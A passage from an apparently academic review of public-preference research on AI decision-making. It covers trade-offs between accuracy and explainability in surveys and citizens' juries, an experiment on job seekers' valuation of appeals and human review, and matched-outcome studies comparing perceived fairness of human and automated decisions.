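In two further studies, Nussberger and colleagues had respondents weigh accuracy against explanation, which Bansak and Paulson did not vary. These studies used a slider instead of a conjoint design. One end stood for an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other for the reverse. Respondents set the slider for five applications: allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving airline seats to standby passengers.

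In studies 3B and 3C, respondents preferred accuracy on average, but their answers varied widely. The average position was 0.36 on the accuracy side of the midpoint in study 3B, with 112 people, and 0.32 in study 3C, with a representative sample of 1,344 Americans. Both averages differed clearly from the midpoint, but the reported statistics imply that each was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from it.

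Respondents moved the slider further towards accuracy when stakes were high, by 0.42 in study 3B, and under scarcity, by 0.30. The same conditions had also led respondents to rate explanations as more important. These findings are compatible, because higher stakes may increase people's desire for explanations but increase their desire for correct decisions even more.

The effects of stakes and scarcity are fragile, however. Respondents in study 3B saw every version of each application, which drew attention to the differences. In study 3C each respondent saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, and the effects fell to 0.28 and 0.15, which the researchers call extremely small. In another experiment that did not mention that stakes and supply could vary, the effect of scarcity was no longer statistically significant.

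The slider also favoured accuracy in some ways. The researchers acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes may have inflated its value. An AI with no accuracy is useless however well it explains itself, so anyone who wanted a usable system had a reason to move away from that end of the slider. Because the slider had no units, the responses also can't show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation.

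### Patients who put explanation first

In healthcare, some surveys have found the opposite preference. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues surveyed 1,027 Danish adults for *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). Each respondent made twelve choices among three hospital AI systems and could reject all three. The systems differed in six features, and the researchers estimated a "part-worth" for every level of each feature, a measure of how attractive that level is. A feature's importance is roughly the difference between the part-worths of its best and worst levels, as a share of the total of these differences across all six features.

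Whether a physician was responsible for the final decision carried 46.8% of the weight, explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8%, and performance only 6.6%. The type of decision and the severity of the disease made up the rest.

Moving from no explanation to one that fell short of a physician's added 0.57 to the part-worth, about the same as moving from a system that was as good as a physician to one that was significantly better (0.59). Moving from the weaker explanation to one as good as a physician's added a further 1.38, so most of the value of explanation came from matching what a physician would give.

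Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, describe a survey of dermatology patients by Haggenmüller and colleagues that produced a similar ranking. In this adaptive conjoint survey, where respondents' earlier answers shaped their later questions, explainability carried 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The difference was wider among patients who had used AI before (29.5% and 16.0%), so the desire for explanations does not seem to come from unfamiliarity with AI. And 41.6% said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached a decision.

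The same review cites a survey by Benda and colleagues that suggests how much this wish depends on accuracy. When an unexplainable system was 90% accurate, 76.6% of participants were uncomfortable with it, and 57.8% still were when it was more than 98% accurate. The share who were uncomfortable fell by only about a quarter, even though the error rate fell by more than 80%. As with the importance ratings that Nussberger and colleagues collected, though, participants didn't have to give anything up when they answered.

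### Jurors who put accuracy first

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear evidence on a policy question and discuss it before giving their views. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors heard expert witnesses, weighed up three systems in small groups, and then voted anonymously.

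System A explained its reasoning fully but was less accurate than human experts. System B matched the experts and gave a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than the experts and explained nothing. The jurors voted on these systems for four uses:

| Use | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (most accurate) |
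|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the survey by Keswani and colleagues, a majority wanted human-like reasoning for allocating a kidney, but they did not have to give up any accuracy to get it. The jurors would have had to accept more failed transplants in return for an explanation, and almost none were willing to. One group compared getting a match to winning a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won".

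Outside medicine, jurors wanted explanations largely for their practical uses. A rejected job applicant could learn what to improve, and an offender could learn what to work on in rehabilitation. Jurors also thought explanations would help people find and correct biases, which worried them more in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine. An explanation is less useful for either purpose to a patient whom a system has correctly matched with a kidney.

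### Why the results differ

The main reason is the range of performance each study offered. The worst system in the Danish survey was as good as a physician, because the researchers assumed that hospitals would not introduce anything worse. Explanation ranged from none to as much as a physician could give. Respondents could therefore put explanation first without risking worse care than they already had. Ploug and colleagues say that including worse systems would probably have changed how much weight respondents gave to performance.

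A rough calculation shows how large the change could be. Using the published average part-worths, performance accounts for about 7% of the total and explanation for about 25%, slightly different from the reported weights. If the options also included a system that is worse than a physician, and that level had an invented part-worth of −2, performance would rise to about 24% and explanation would fall to about 20%, even though people would want explanations just as much as before.

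In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of medical visits in which an AI examined a photograph of a rash. The AI's performance had the largest effect. Raising it from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist made people 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, compared with 18.4 points for the presence of a clinician and 11.1 points for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

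A clinician's presence was worth more than better performance if the comparison starts, as the Danish survey did, from a system that is already as good as an ordinary doctor. In Bracic and colleagues' survey, an AI as good as a general practitioner was worth 19.1 points more than a worse one. Improving from there to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points for a clinician's presence. The two surveys used different features, since Bracic and colleagues did not vary explanations and a clinician can be present without being responsible. But both suggest that people first want an AI to be as good as a doctor, and then care more about having a doctor involved than about further gains in performance.

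Describing performance in words makes the range harder to judge. "Significantly better" than a physician could mean one fewer error in a hundred or ten fewer. Ploug and colleagues used words because they feared that percentages would be hard to understand and falsely precise, but their respondents may have imagined different improvements. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiment with job seekers by stating the percentage of qualified applicants whom a system wrongly rejects.

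The jurors saw the same three systems each time, so the range cannot explain why they voted differently on strokes and recruitment. High stakes cannot explain it either, since a wrong decision in criminal justice can also ruin a life. A better explanation is that jurors doubted whether accuracy meant much in some of these fields. They thought a job did not necessarily have one best candidate, and some doubted that an AI could judge whether someone would reoffend. One juror wrote that accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were so subjective. People have less reason to give up an explanation for accuracy if they don't believe that the more accurate system gets the right answer.

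The choice of witnesses may also have contributed. For the medical uses, the jurors heard from people close to the patients, including someone waiting for a kidney. For recruitment and criminal justice, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, but not from rejected applicants or defendants. The vote on recruitment also differed by city, with the Coventry jury giving System B 14 of its 18 votes and the Manchester jury splitting equally among the three systems.

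Jurors also had more time to deliberate than survey respondents. They heard days of evidence and could think about what a missed stroke means, while respondents clicked through twelve screens. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. Most of the 36 later chose the unexplained system for both medical uses. The evidence may have influenced them, but the earlier question was about removing humans from decisions and did not mention explanations. To measure the effect of deliberation, researchers would need to give jurors the same choice before and after discussion, or give it to a similar group that had not deliberated.

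People who use an AI system may also weigh process against performance differently from people who are subject to its decisions. Ploug and colleagues cite a study of industry experts who chose between AI systems for maintaining aircraft turbines. Performance accounted for 61% of the weight in their choices and explainability for 20%. Those experts were choosing a tool for their own work, whereas the Danish respondents imagined themselves as patients. The studies also differed in subject and in the features they offered, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

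### When the choice is real

The choices in these surveys had no consequences for respondents, so nobody who chose the system that explained itself received a worse diagnosis as a result. People often choose differently when a choice won't affect them, an effect known as hypothetical bias. Although the choices in a conjoint experiment are also hypothetical, the format may reduce one cause of the bias, the wish to look good, because respondents choose between whole profiles and do not have to declare openly for or against fairness.

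In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) tested the method by comparing survey answers with the votes Swiss citizens had cast on immigrants' citizenship applications. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, cite this work as evidence that conjoint choices can resemble real ones. The result is encouraging, but the voters were deciding about other people and gave up nothing themselves. A survey could predict such votes well and still overstate what patients would give up for an explanation of their own diagnosis.

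Schaap and Bosse made the same comparison for AI, using control over the final decision as the process feature. In their first experiment, 211 people imagined investing part of their income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option promised a return of 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or invested the money automatically. The algorithm's promised return accounted for 25.5% of the variation in preferences, and the expert's for 20.1%. Control over the algorithm accounted for 1.4%, and control over the expert for 2.0%.

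In the second experiment, 210 people had £1 of real money to invest, and those with control could cancel the investment and keep the pound. The promised returns mattered about as much as before, but the small preference for control seen in the imagined version was no longer detectable. Control accounted for 0.5% of the variation with the algorithm and almost none with the expert, and neither effect was statistically significant.

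This is weak support for the idea that people overstate their concern for process when nothing is at stake for them. The researchers had planned their samples to detect medium-sized effects, so the second experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the first. People may also care less about controlling one pound than a tenth of their monthly income. And the difference between 3% and 21% is so large that it would probably outweigh most other considerations, just as very low accuracy would in a survey about explanations.

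Hypothetical choices can also depend on how researchers describe the consequences. Mourali and colleagues suspected that percentages had made it hard to see the full consequences of using the less accurate algorithm, so they ran a second experiment about loans with 594 people. They gave the errors as numbers of applicants, explained the consequences for the bank and for those it wrongly refused, and excluded anyone who twice failed a comprehension check. When the fairer algorithm was 10 points less accurate, the estimated probability of choosing it was 38%, compared with 56% in the original survey. The samples and scenarios differed, but the drop is a reason not to treat any one estimate of how much accuracy people will trade for another value as fixed.

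Control mattered far more in Schaap and Bosse's third experiment, which was about dating rather than money. In it, 210 people imagined that an algorithm or a human expert would choose a date for them, with a matching accuracy of either 75% or 95%. Control over the decision accounted for 14.8% of the variation with the algorithm and 13.3% with the expert, compared with 10.1% and 7.5% for accuracy. Having the final say therefore mattered more to them than a 20-percentage-point improvement in accuracy. But some of its value is instrumental, because it lets people turn down a bad match. The experiment was also hypothetical, so it is unclear whether people using a real dating service would give up as much accuracy to keep control.

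## A test of whether people value procedure only because it corrects errors

Trade-off studies show how much weight people give to process, but not why. A patient who prefers to have a doctor involved may just want someone to catch mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt designed their experiment on automated hiring to test this explanation. If people want a safeguard only because it corrects errors, they should want it more when there are more errors to correct.

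The researchers recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States, three-quarters of whom said that an AI system had evaluated them before. Each person chose eight times between two hiring systems whose features varied randomly. In some systems the AI decided alone. In others it made a suggestion and a human decided, or it screened applicants first and a human chose from those who remained. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. A system could also offer an explanation, an appeal, the right to opt out and have a human assess the application from the start, or an independent audit for bias.

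Human involvement had the largest effect of any process feature. Compared with an AI that decided alone, a human who decided after an AI suggestion raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.287, and a human who decided after AI screening raised it by 0.257. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 0.285, about as much as human involvement did. An appeal raised it by 0.156, an opt-out by 0.129, an explanation by 0.128 and a bias audit by 0.068.

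The average effect does not seem to come from a minority with strong feelings. About 77% of respondents chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, though eight choices per person measure individual preferences only roughly. Respondents who had been evaluated by an AI before valued human involvement about as much as the others did.

### What the error-correction account predicts

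Appeals provide the clearest test because correcting mistakes is their most obvious function. Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that appeals let society use what litigants know about wrong decisions. This takes few resources because the higher court hears only some cases. Similarly, a rejected job applicant may know of a qualification that the hiring system overlooked.

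Suppose that appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections, whatever the system's error rate. Out of 100 qualified applicants, a system with a 10% error rate rejects ten, and appeals reverse five of those rejections. A system with a 30% error rate rejects thirty, and appeals reverse fifteen. Appeals therefore help three times as many applicants in the worse system.

The measured effect of 0.156 is an average over error rates with a mean of 20%. If the value of an appeal were proportional to the error rate, it would be about 0.08 at 10% and 0.23 at 30%, a rise of roughly 0.16. These figures are only illustrative. Wang and colleagues predicted that the value would rise with the error rate, but did not predict by how much.

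The alternative account, which the researchers call performance-independent, is that a procedure keeps its value however well the system performs, perhaps because it shows respect for the applicant. In their original plan, they called the two accounts "instrumental" and "non-instrumental". The new names are more precise, because an appeal could help an applicant in ways unrelated to the error rate.

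### Testing for no change

An equivalence test can show that the value of an appeal stays about the same, by checking whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, because it only checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with an effect of zero, and a small or noisy study may fail to detect a real effect. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a tutorial, describes the usual procedure of two one-sided tests, one for whether the effect is below an upper bound and one for whether it is above a lower bound. If both are significant, researchers can conclude that the effect lies between the bounds.

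Wang and colleagues fixed their bounds at −0.05 and +0.05 before examining the data. They tested how much a feature's value changed as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. A feature passed if the 90% confidence interval for this change lay entirely within the bounds. The table compares the results with the rise expected if each feature's value were strictly proportional to the error rate, calculated in the same way as for appeals.

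| Feature | Average effect | Rise if value were proportional to errors (illustration) | Observed change | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 0.156 | 0.16 | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | 0.13 | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 |
| Explanation | 0.128 | 0.13 | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | 0.07 | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 |
| Human involvement (both forms) | 0.272 | 0.27 | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 |

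All the features except human involvement passed, and none gained value as the error-correction account predicts. The evidence is strongest for appeals, where even the top of the interval, 0.022, is only about a seventh of the rise that a proportional value would produce. For bias audits, the top of the interval is nearly half of the predicted rise, so a good part of an audit's value could still depend on errors. The flat result for explanations fits Nussberger and colleagues' earlier finding that people rated explanations only slightly less important for more accurate systems.

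Careless answers could make a real change look smaller than it is. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight published conjoint studies and asked people the same question twice, a few moments apart. People gave the same answer only about 77% of the time, and nobody reported noticing the repetition. By the paper's formula, this inconsistency shrinks effects to about 73% of their true size. If the job seekers were equally inconsistent, correcting for it would raise the highest upper limit among the four features that passed from 0.032 to about 0.044, which is still within the bound, although this calculation ignores uncertainty in the correction itself.

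### What an appeal is worth in errors

The experiment also lets us express the value of an appeal in errors avoided. Each additional percentage point of wrongful rejections lowered the probability of choosing a system by about 0.014. If a system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, an appeal process that corrected all of these errors would therefore be worth about 0.14. Respondents valued an appeal from such a system at 0.150, about as much as correcting every wrongful rejection, though they knew nothing about how often appeals succeeded.

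This comparison is not in the paper, and it assumes that cutting errors from 10% to zero is worth as much as cutting them from 20% to 10%. Respondents never saw a system without errors, and they might have put a special value on a guarantee that no qualified applicant would lose out. If they did not, correcting the stated errors can explain the whole value of an appeal only if people expected appeals to succeed almost every time.

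Human involvement is even harder to explain as a way of correcting errors. At a 10% error rate, it was worth 0.286, about twice the value of removing every wrongful rejection. Respondents may have expected a human to help in ways the error rate doesn't capture, such as being less biased or more open to persuasion. These benefits would also be instrumental, but they wouldn't come from reducing wrongful rejections.

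### The exception

Human involvement failed the equivalence test because its value appeared to fall as errors increased. Its value was 0.285 and 0.289 at the two lower error rates and 0.239 at the highest. The error-correction account predicts the opposite, since a human reviewer would have more mistakes to catch in the worst system.

But the evidence for this fall depends on the statistical model. The main analysis used a linear model, which treats a rise from 20% to 30% in the chance of being chosen as equal to a rise from 50% to 60%. A logit model works with the odds instead, which keeps predicted probabilities between zero and one. In the logit model, the change in the value of human involvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

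The published averages show how the two models can lead to different conclusions. At a 10% error rate, the averages imply that people chose an AI-alone system about 45% of the time and a system with a human about 74% of the time. At 30%, the figures are roughly 20% and 44%. The gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to 24, but adding a human multiplies the odds of a system being chosen by about 3.4 at the lower error rate and 3.1 at the higher one. People so rarely choose an AI that decides alone and makes many mistakes that its share has little room to fall further, so Wang and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusion from the smaller gap.

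Another result also depends on the choice of model. In the linear model, people valued an appeal slightly more, by 0.025, when a human was already involved, as the researchers had predicted. In the logit model, this difference was not significant (p = 0.31). In both models, people valued an appeal about the same at different error rates.

The researchers also compared the two forms of human involvement. When the AI only makes suggestions, a human can see the applicants it would reject, but when the AI screens first, those applicants never reach a human. People who want a human to catch wrongful rejections should therefore care more about this difference as errors increase. The preference for suggestions over screening changed by 0.005 between the lowest and highest error rates. This is weak evidence because the preference averaged only about 0.03, so a proportional rise would also have been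 about 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval, which extends to 0.036, includes a rise of that size.

### Other explanations for a flat line

Respondents may have believed that appeals work less well in systems that make more errors. An employer that tolerates a 30% error rate might not take much care over appeals. If people expected appeals to reverse 90% of mistakes at a 10% error rate but only 30% at a 30% rate, they would expect nine successful appeals per 100 qualified applicants in both cases. An appeal would then be worth the same at both error rates, even to people who cared only about correcting errors. This explanation does require people to have great confidence in a good employer's appeals. Wang and colleagues mention the possibility but cannot test it, because they did not tell respondents how often appeals succeeded or ask what they expected.

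Respondents may also have seen the option to appeal as a sign that the original decisions were better. This would be reasonable, since Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal leads judges to make better initial decisions. Respondents saw an error rate for each system, but they may have thought that the true rate was lower when the employer allowed appeals. If they took the same few points off every stated rate, an appeal would gain about the same value at a stated rate of 10% as at 30%. Dafoe and colleagues warned about this kind of inference from one feature to another. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, point out that the standard conjoint design cannot measure such effects, because it sets every feature at random.

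An appeal can also be useful to a job applicant whom the system rejected correctly, because a second review gives them another chance at the job. An applicant who values the appeal for that chance values it instrumentally, but how much they value it need not depend on how many qualified people the system wrongly rejects.

It is less plausible that people simply ignored the error rates, since these strongly affected their choices. Excluding the 146 respondents who failed an attention check also barely changed the average effect of each feature. But people can notice both the error rate and the appeal without considering how one affects the other. They may just count a system's good and bad points, giving an appeal the same credit whatever the error rate.

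The opt-out results are consistent with this kind of counting. The right to have a human assess an application from the start should be less valuable when a human already makes the decision, yet its value was the same. Some applicants may still have wanted to keep the AI out entirely. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate conjoint survey on AI policy, also found no significant interactions between pairs of features in its main test. So when a feature's value doesn't change with the other features, that may partly reflect how people answer conjoint questions.

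Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so there were always mistakes for an appeal to correct. Someone might want an appeal whenever there is a real risk of an unfair rejection, without caring much whether that risk is 10% or 30%. That person would value an appeal about equally at every error rate in the experiment, even if they would see no value in it when there were no errors.

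The performance-independent account does not strictly predict that people will value an appeal equally at every error rate, either. People who see an appeal as a mark of respect might want it more from an employer that often treats applicants wrongly. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that fair procedures matter most to people who get bad outcomes. But those studies varied the result each person received, whereas the job seekers saw only how often a system made mistakes. The experiment therefore counts against a simple error-correction account without showing that people value appeals for their own sake.

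### A design that could separate the explanations

A better test would tell people what the appeals achieve. For example, one system might wrongly reject 10 of every 100 qualified applicants and another 30, with appeals reinstating five in each case. Respondents would then not have to estimate or calculate how many errors appeals correct. Researchers could vary the number of successful appeals separately from the number of wrongful rejections. If people want appeals only to correct errors, the value they place on appeals should depend on how many applicants are reinstated. To account for the wish for a second chance, the description would also have to state how often appeals help applicants the system rightly rejected.

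The experiment should include a system that makes no errors. If respondents believed that description and still valued an appeal, its value to them could not come from correcting mistakes. To check their belief, researchers would need to ask how many errors people expected, ideally in a separate group so that the question did not influence the choices. An appeal that never succeeds would be a poor test because applicants might find it insulting. The students who spoke after the experimenter had set their goal did value being heard, but nobody had promised them that speaking could change the result.

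Researchers could test whether people treat an appeal as a sign of quality by hiding the error rate from a random half of respondents. If people infer a lower error rate from an appeal, those who cannot see the rate should value the appeal more. If both groups valued it similarly, that explanation would be less likely, though respondents could still infer other virtues from an appeal, such as that the employer treats its staff well.

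Moving the experiment to real job applications would raise the stakes, but the number of applications would be a poor measure of what people value, because people who need work may apply even if they dislike the procedure. On five-point scales, the job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24, and those employers' right to decide this way at 2.85. A more useful field experiment would let applicants for the same job choose between two procedures, perhaps a quick decision with no appeal and a slower one with an appeal. The original survey described every safeguard as free, but real appeals take time and effort, and the delay that applicants accepted would show how much they valued an appeal.

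## The same result produced by a person or by a machine

The job seekers valued human involvement more than any other safeguard, but they may have expected a human to pick better applicants. Matched-outcome experiments reduce the influence of such expectations by giving every participant the same result. For example, researchers might show all the participants a letter refusing a child a daycare place, but tell some that an official made the decision and others that a computer did.

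Experimenters hold different things fixed. In the letter example, a single decision is fixed. Other researchers fix the decision-maker's record by showing participants a series of decisions with the same successes and mistakes. Some experiments randomly give participants good or bad news and also vary the process, so the researchers can compare the effect of the news with the effect of the process. But some prominent comparisons of human and machine decisions don't tell participants the result, so participants have to imagine how well each decision-maker would do.

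### When participants have to imagine the result

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) asked 228 people in the United States about decisions at work. Each person read about one decision, made by either a manager or an algorithm, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7. For choosing job applicants to interview, the manager scored 5.78 and the algorithm 4.20. The gap was larger for evaluating call-centre staff, at 6.11 against 3.39. For assigning maintenance work in a factory and calling a barista in for a shift, the differences were about a third of a point and not statistically significant. Lee concluded that people find algorithms as fair as managers at "mechanical" tasks but less fair at tasks that seem to need human skills.

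The scenarios also differed in whether readers learned the result. Readers knew that the factory worker had to check a particular component and that the barista had to come in at a few hours' notice, but not whether the applicant got an interview or how the call-centre worker was evaluated. The large gaps appeared only where readers had to imagine the result, and their comments suggest that they expected the algorithm to do badly. Many thought it would lack intuition, or would overlook a good applicant whose résumé missed the right keywords. In a pilot survey, 21 people had also expected managers to do these two tasks better than algorithms. Participants answered in September 2016, when it was easier to believe that a computer could not follow the tone of a phone call.

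The small gaps are not good evidence of indifference either, because each version had fewer than 30 readers on average. For shift scheduling, the data are compatible with the manager having an advantage of more than a point.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, also left out the results, but they asked participants how accurate they expected each procedure to be. The 1,598 participants, recruited in the United States, read about decisions on where to send police, which students to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Each read about one of four procedures and rated it from 1 to 7.

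| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human who sees the computer's assessment and always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually relies on the computer's assessment | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| A computer alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated the mixed procedure with a lot of human involvement highest, so they were not simply opposed to using machines. Much of its advantage over a human alone was associated with higher expected accuracy. Expected accuracy makes it harder to explain the low rating for the computer alone. Participants expected the computer to be about as accurate as a human alone, and controlling for expected accuracy barely changed the fairness gap between the two.

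This result may not show that people value a human decision for its own sake, because the accuracy question covered only the estimate behind the decision, such as a refugee's chance of finding work. A participant could trust that estimate and still expect the computer to handle an unusual family badly. Participants also read that no human could override the computer, so some may have objected to the missing safeguard. The gap of 0.25 points was also only about a sixth of a standard deviation, far smaller than the gaps Lee found for hiring and evaluation.

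### The same letter and the same mistakes

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, did state the result. They showed official letters to 4,250 people in Germany, using quotas to match the population in age, gender and education. The letters concerned an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application to a master's programme. About half the participants saw letters signed by an official. The others saw unsigned letters and read that the decision was fully automated.

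The researchers also varied the reasons given for the decision. Some participants read no reason, some read only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and some read the general rule for such decisions. The rest read the rule and a reason specific to the case. In the daycare letter, a "causal" reason was that the centres the mother had chosen were full. A "counterfactual" reason was that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

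The table shows how fair participants found each letter compared with a signed letter that gave no reasons. The differences are in points on a seven-point scale, calculated from the researchers' regression, which adjusts for the scenario and participants' backgrounds.

| Reasons in the letter | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.40 | −0.28 |
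| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| Rule and causal reason | +0.82 | +0.64 |
| Rule and counterfactual reason | +0.74 | +0.53 |

Case-specific reasons raised the ratings of both kinds of letter, but raised those of automated letters more. In the unadjusted averages, signed letters scored more than 0.47 points higher than automated ones without a case-specific reason, but only 0.17 or 0.21 points higher with one. An official's signature may suggest that someone looked at the case, while an automated letter gives no such sign unless it mentions the mother's own choices. With a case-specific reason, the gap was under a tenth of a point for the master's programme, but for daycare it was still 0.26 with a causal reason and 0.36 with a counterfactual one.

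An automated letter with a case-specific reason also scored higher than a letter that an official had signed but that gave no such reason, so the reason mattered more to these readers than the official's involvement. This comparison is more useful to designers of AI systems than the overall gap, because they can have a system give reasons even though they cannot make it human.

However, participants who read the reasons also learned more about the result. If every centre the mother chose is full, the refusal was unavoidable, whereas a refusal without reasons might be a mistake. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment separately, but the researchers averaged the two ratings because they were so closely correlated (0.88). Some of the increase may therefore reflect greater confidence that the decision was right.

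That explanation fits the reference to "applicable regulations" less well. The reference added 0.30 points to the automated letters and 0.40 to the signed ones, although readers learned nothing about the case from it. People may value even the form of a justification, or they may take the reference as a sign that the authority followed its rules. An organisation can apparently make a decision seem somewhat fairer without explaining it.

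A letter shows only one decision, so readers still have to guess how often the decision-maker gets things wrong. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, reduced this uncertainty by showing 179 participants ten loan applicants, one at a time, each with an estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying. Participants judged whether the estimate was right and then learned whether the applicant had repaid. The researchers attributed the estimates to a credit analyst for some participants and to a statistical model for others. In both groups, four of the ten estimates were wrong, all of them for applicants who did repay.

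Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst, by 0.33 standard deviations, and were less willing to have their own bank use it, by 0.53. They also rated it as less accurate, by 0.27, although they had seen the same estimates and the same mistakes. People may therefore judge two decision-makers' performance differently even when their records are identical. In the formula, *b* differed even though the researchers had fixed *O* as far as possible.

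Before the first mistake, ratings of the analyst and the model hardly differed. Some participants then saw four mistakes spread evenly between men and women, while others saw a biased set in which all four were about women. After a mistake from the biased set, fairness ratings fell 0.43 standard deviations further for the model than for the analyst. After an unbiased mistake, the drops did not differ significantly.

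This may be a double standard, but participants may also have reasonably inferred very different consequences from the same ten estimates. A bank can apply one model to every applicant, so a bias in the model could affect thousands of women, while a single analyst handles far fewer cases.

### Good news and bad news

In these experiments, people judged decisions about somebody else. People have more reason to care about the result when the decision is about them, and some researchers have tested how much more they care by giving participants good or bad news about themselves.

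Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They told the workers that an algorithm would decide whether they earned a "Master" qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay better. But the researchers gave each worker a pass or a fail at random. They analysed 579 responses.

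Failing lowered ratings of the algorithm's fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. Learning that the algorithm made more mistakes about some demographic groups than others lowered ratings by 0.40 points. The researchers also varied who had built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or rules written by experts, whether the organisation published details about it, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. None of these features had a significant average effect, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

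So workers cared more about passing than about how the organisation had built and used the algorithm. But the process features were weak, since publishing an algorithm's inputs and accuracy on a website does not tell a worker why she failed. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, case-specific reasons raised the ratings of automated letters by 1.1 to 1.2 points, slightly more than failing lowered ratings in this one. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and questions, but it suggests that the kind of information matters a great deal.

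The estimate for staff review was also imprecise. Staff review raised fairness by 0.09 points, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.31. The data cannot rule out an effect as large as the 0.25-point difference between a human and a computer in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment. Every version of the staff-review experiment involved an algorithm, so it cannot show how workers would have reacted to the same news from a person.

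*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 929 participants. Its four scenarios all involved an AI and combined good or bad results with three levels of transparency. Whether the result was good or bad was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, trust and acceptance. The data favoured the hypothesis that transparency had no average effect, although its effect varied with the type of task.

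An experiment in real university courses provides direct evidence that students' reactions to a decision do not depend on whether they think a person or an AI made it. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) studied how 329 students in 39 courses reacted when they received topics for presentations or projects. Students entered their preferences online, and the same matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course. In some courses, the lecturer told students that an AI had made the allocation. In others, the lecturer took a break of two or three minutes and then claimed to have made it personally.

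The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the effect of the decision-maker on fairness, the Bayes factor was 0.19, so the data were about five times as probable if the decision-maker made no difference as if it made one. The results for trust, satisfaction and outrage also favoured no difference. Telling students that the process was fair made no apparent difference to their fairness ratings either.

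Students who were happier with their topics rated the process as much fairer, and the researchers concluded that the result determines how students perceive the process. But the researchers asked students afterwards how favourable the allocation had been, rather than assigning good and bad topics at random, so students who liked the process may have rated their topics more favourably. The experiments by Wang, Harper and Zhu and by Esch, Werner and colleagues give stronger evidence that results matter, because those researchers controlled the results.

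The finding about the decision-maker is more secure, but it may not apply far beyond this setting. The stakes were low, and matching students to the topics they asked for takes little judgment and no assessment of their ability or character. Trust may also have differed between the lecturer and the AI. Among students who were not told whether the process was fair, average trust was 4.13 out of 5 for the lecturer and 3.72 for the AI. Among those who were told it was fair, the averages were almost equal (4.02 and 3.98). The Bayes factor for this pattern was inconclusive.

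People may even react better to an unfavourable decision when a machine makes it. *For me or against me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 participants on decisions that were good or bad for the person concerned. When the decision was bad, participants thought an AI was fairer than a human and reacted less negatively to it. Henning and Langenbach found the opposite with their letters, possibly because their participants were observers, whereas someone rejected by a manager may suspect dislike or favouritism. In the university courses, the students' reactions to the two decision-makers did not depend on how favourable they found the result, but getting an unwanted presentation topic probably did most students little harm.

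### Choosing the algorithm in advance

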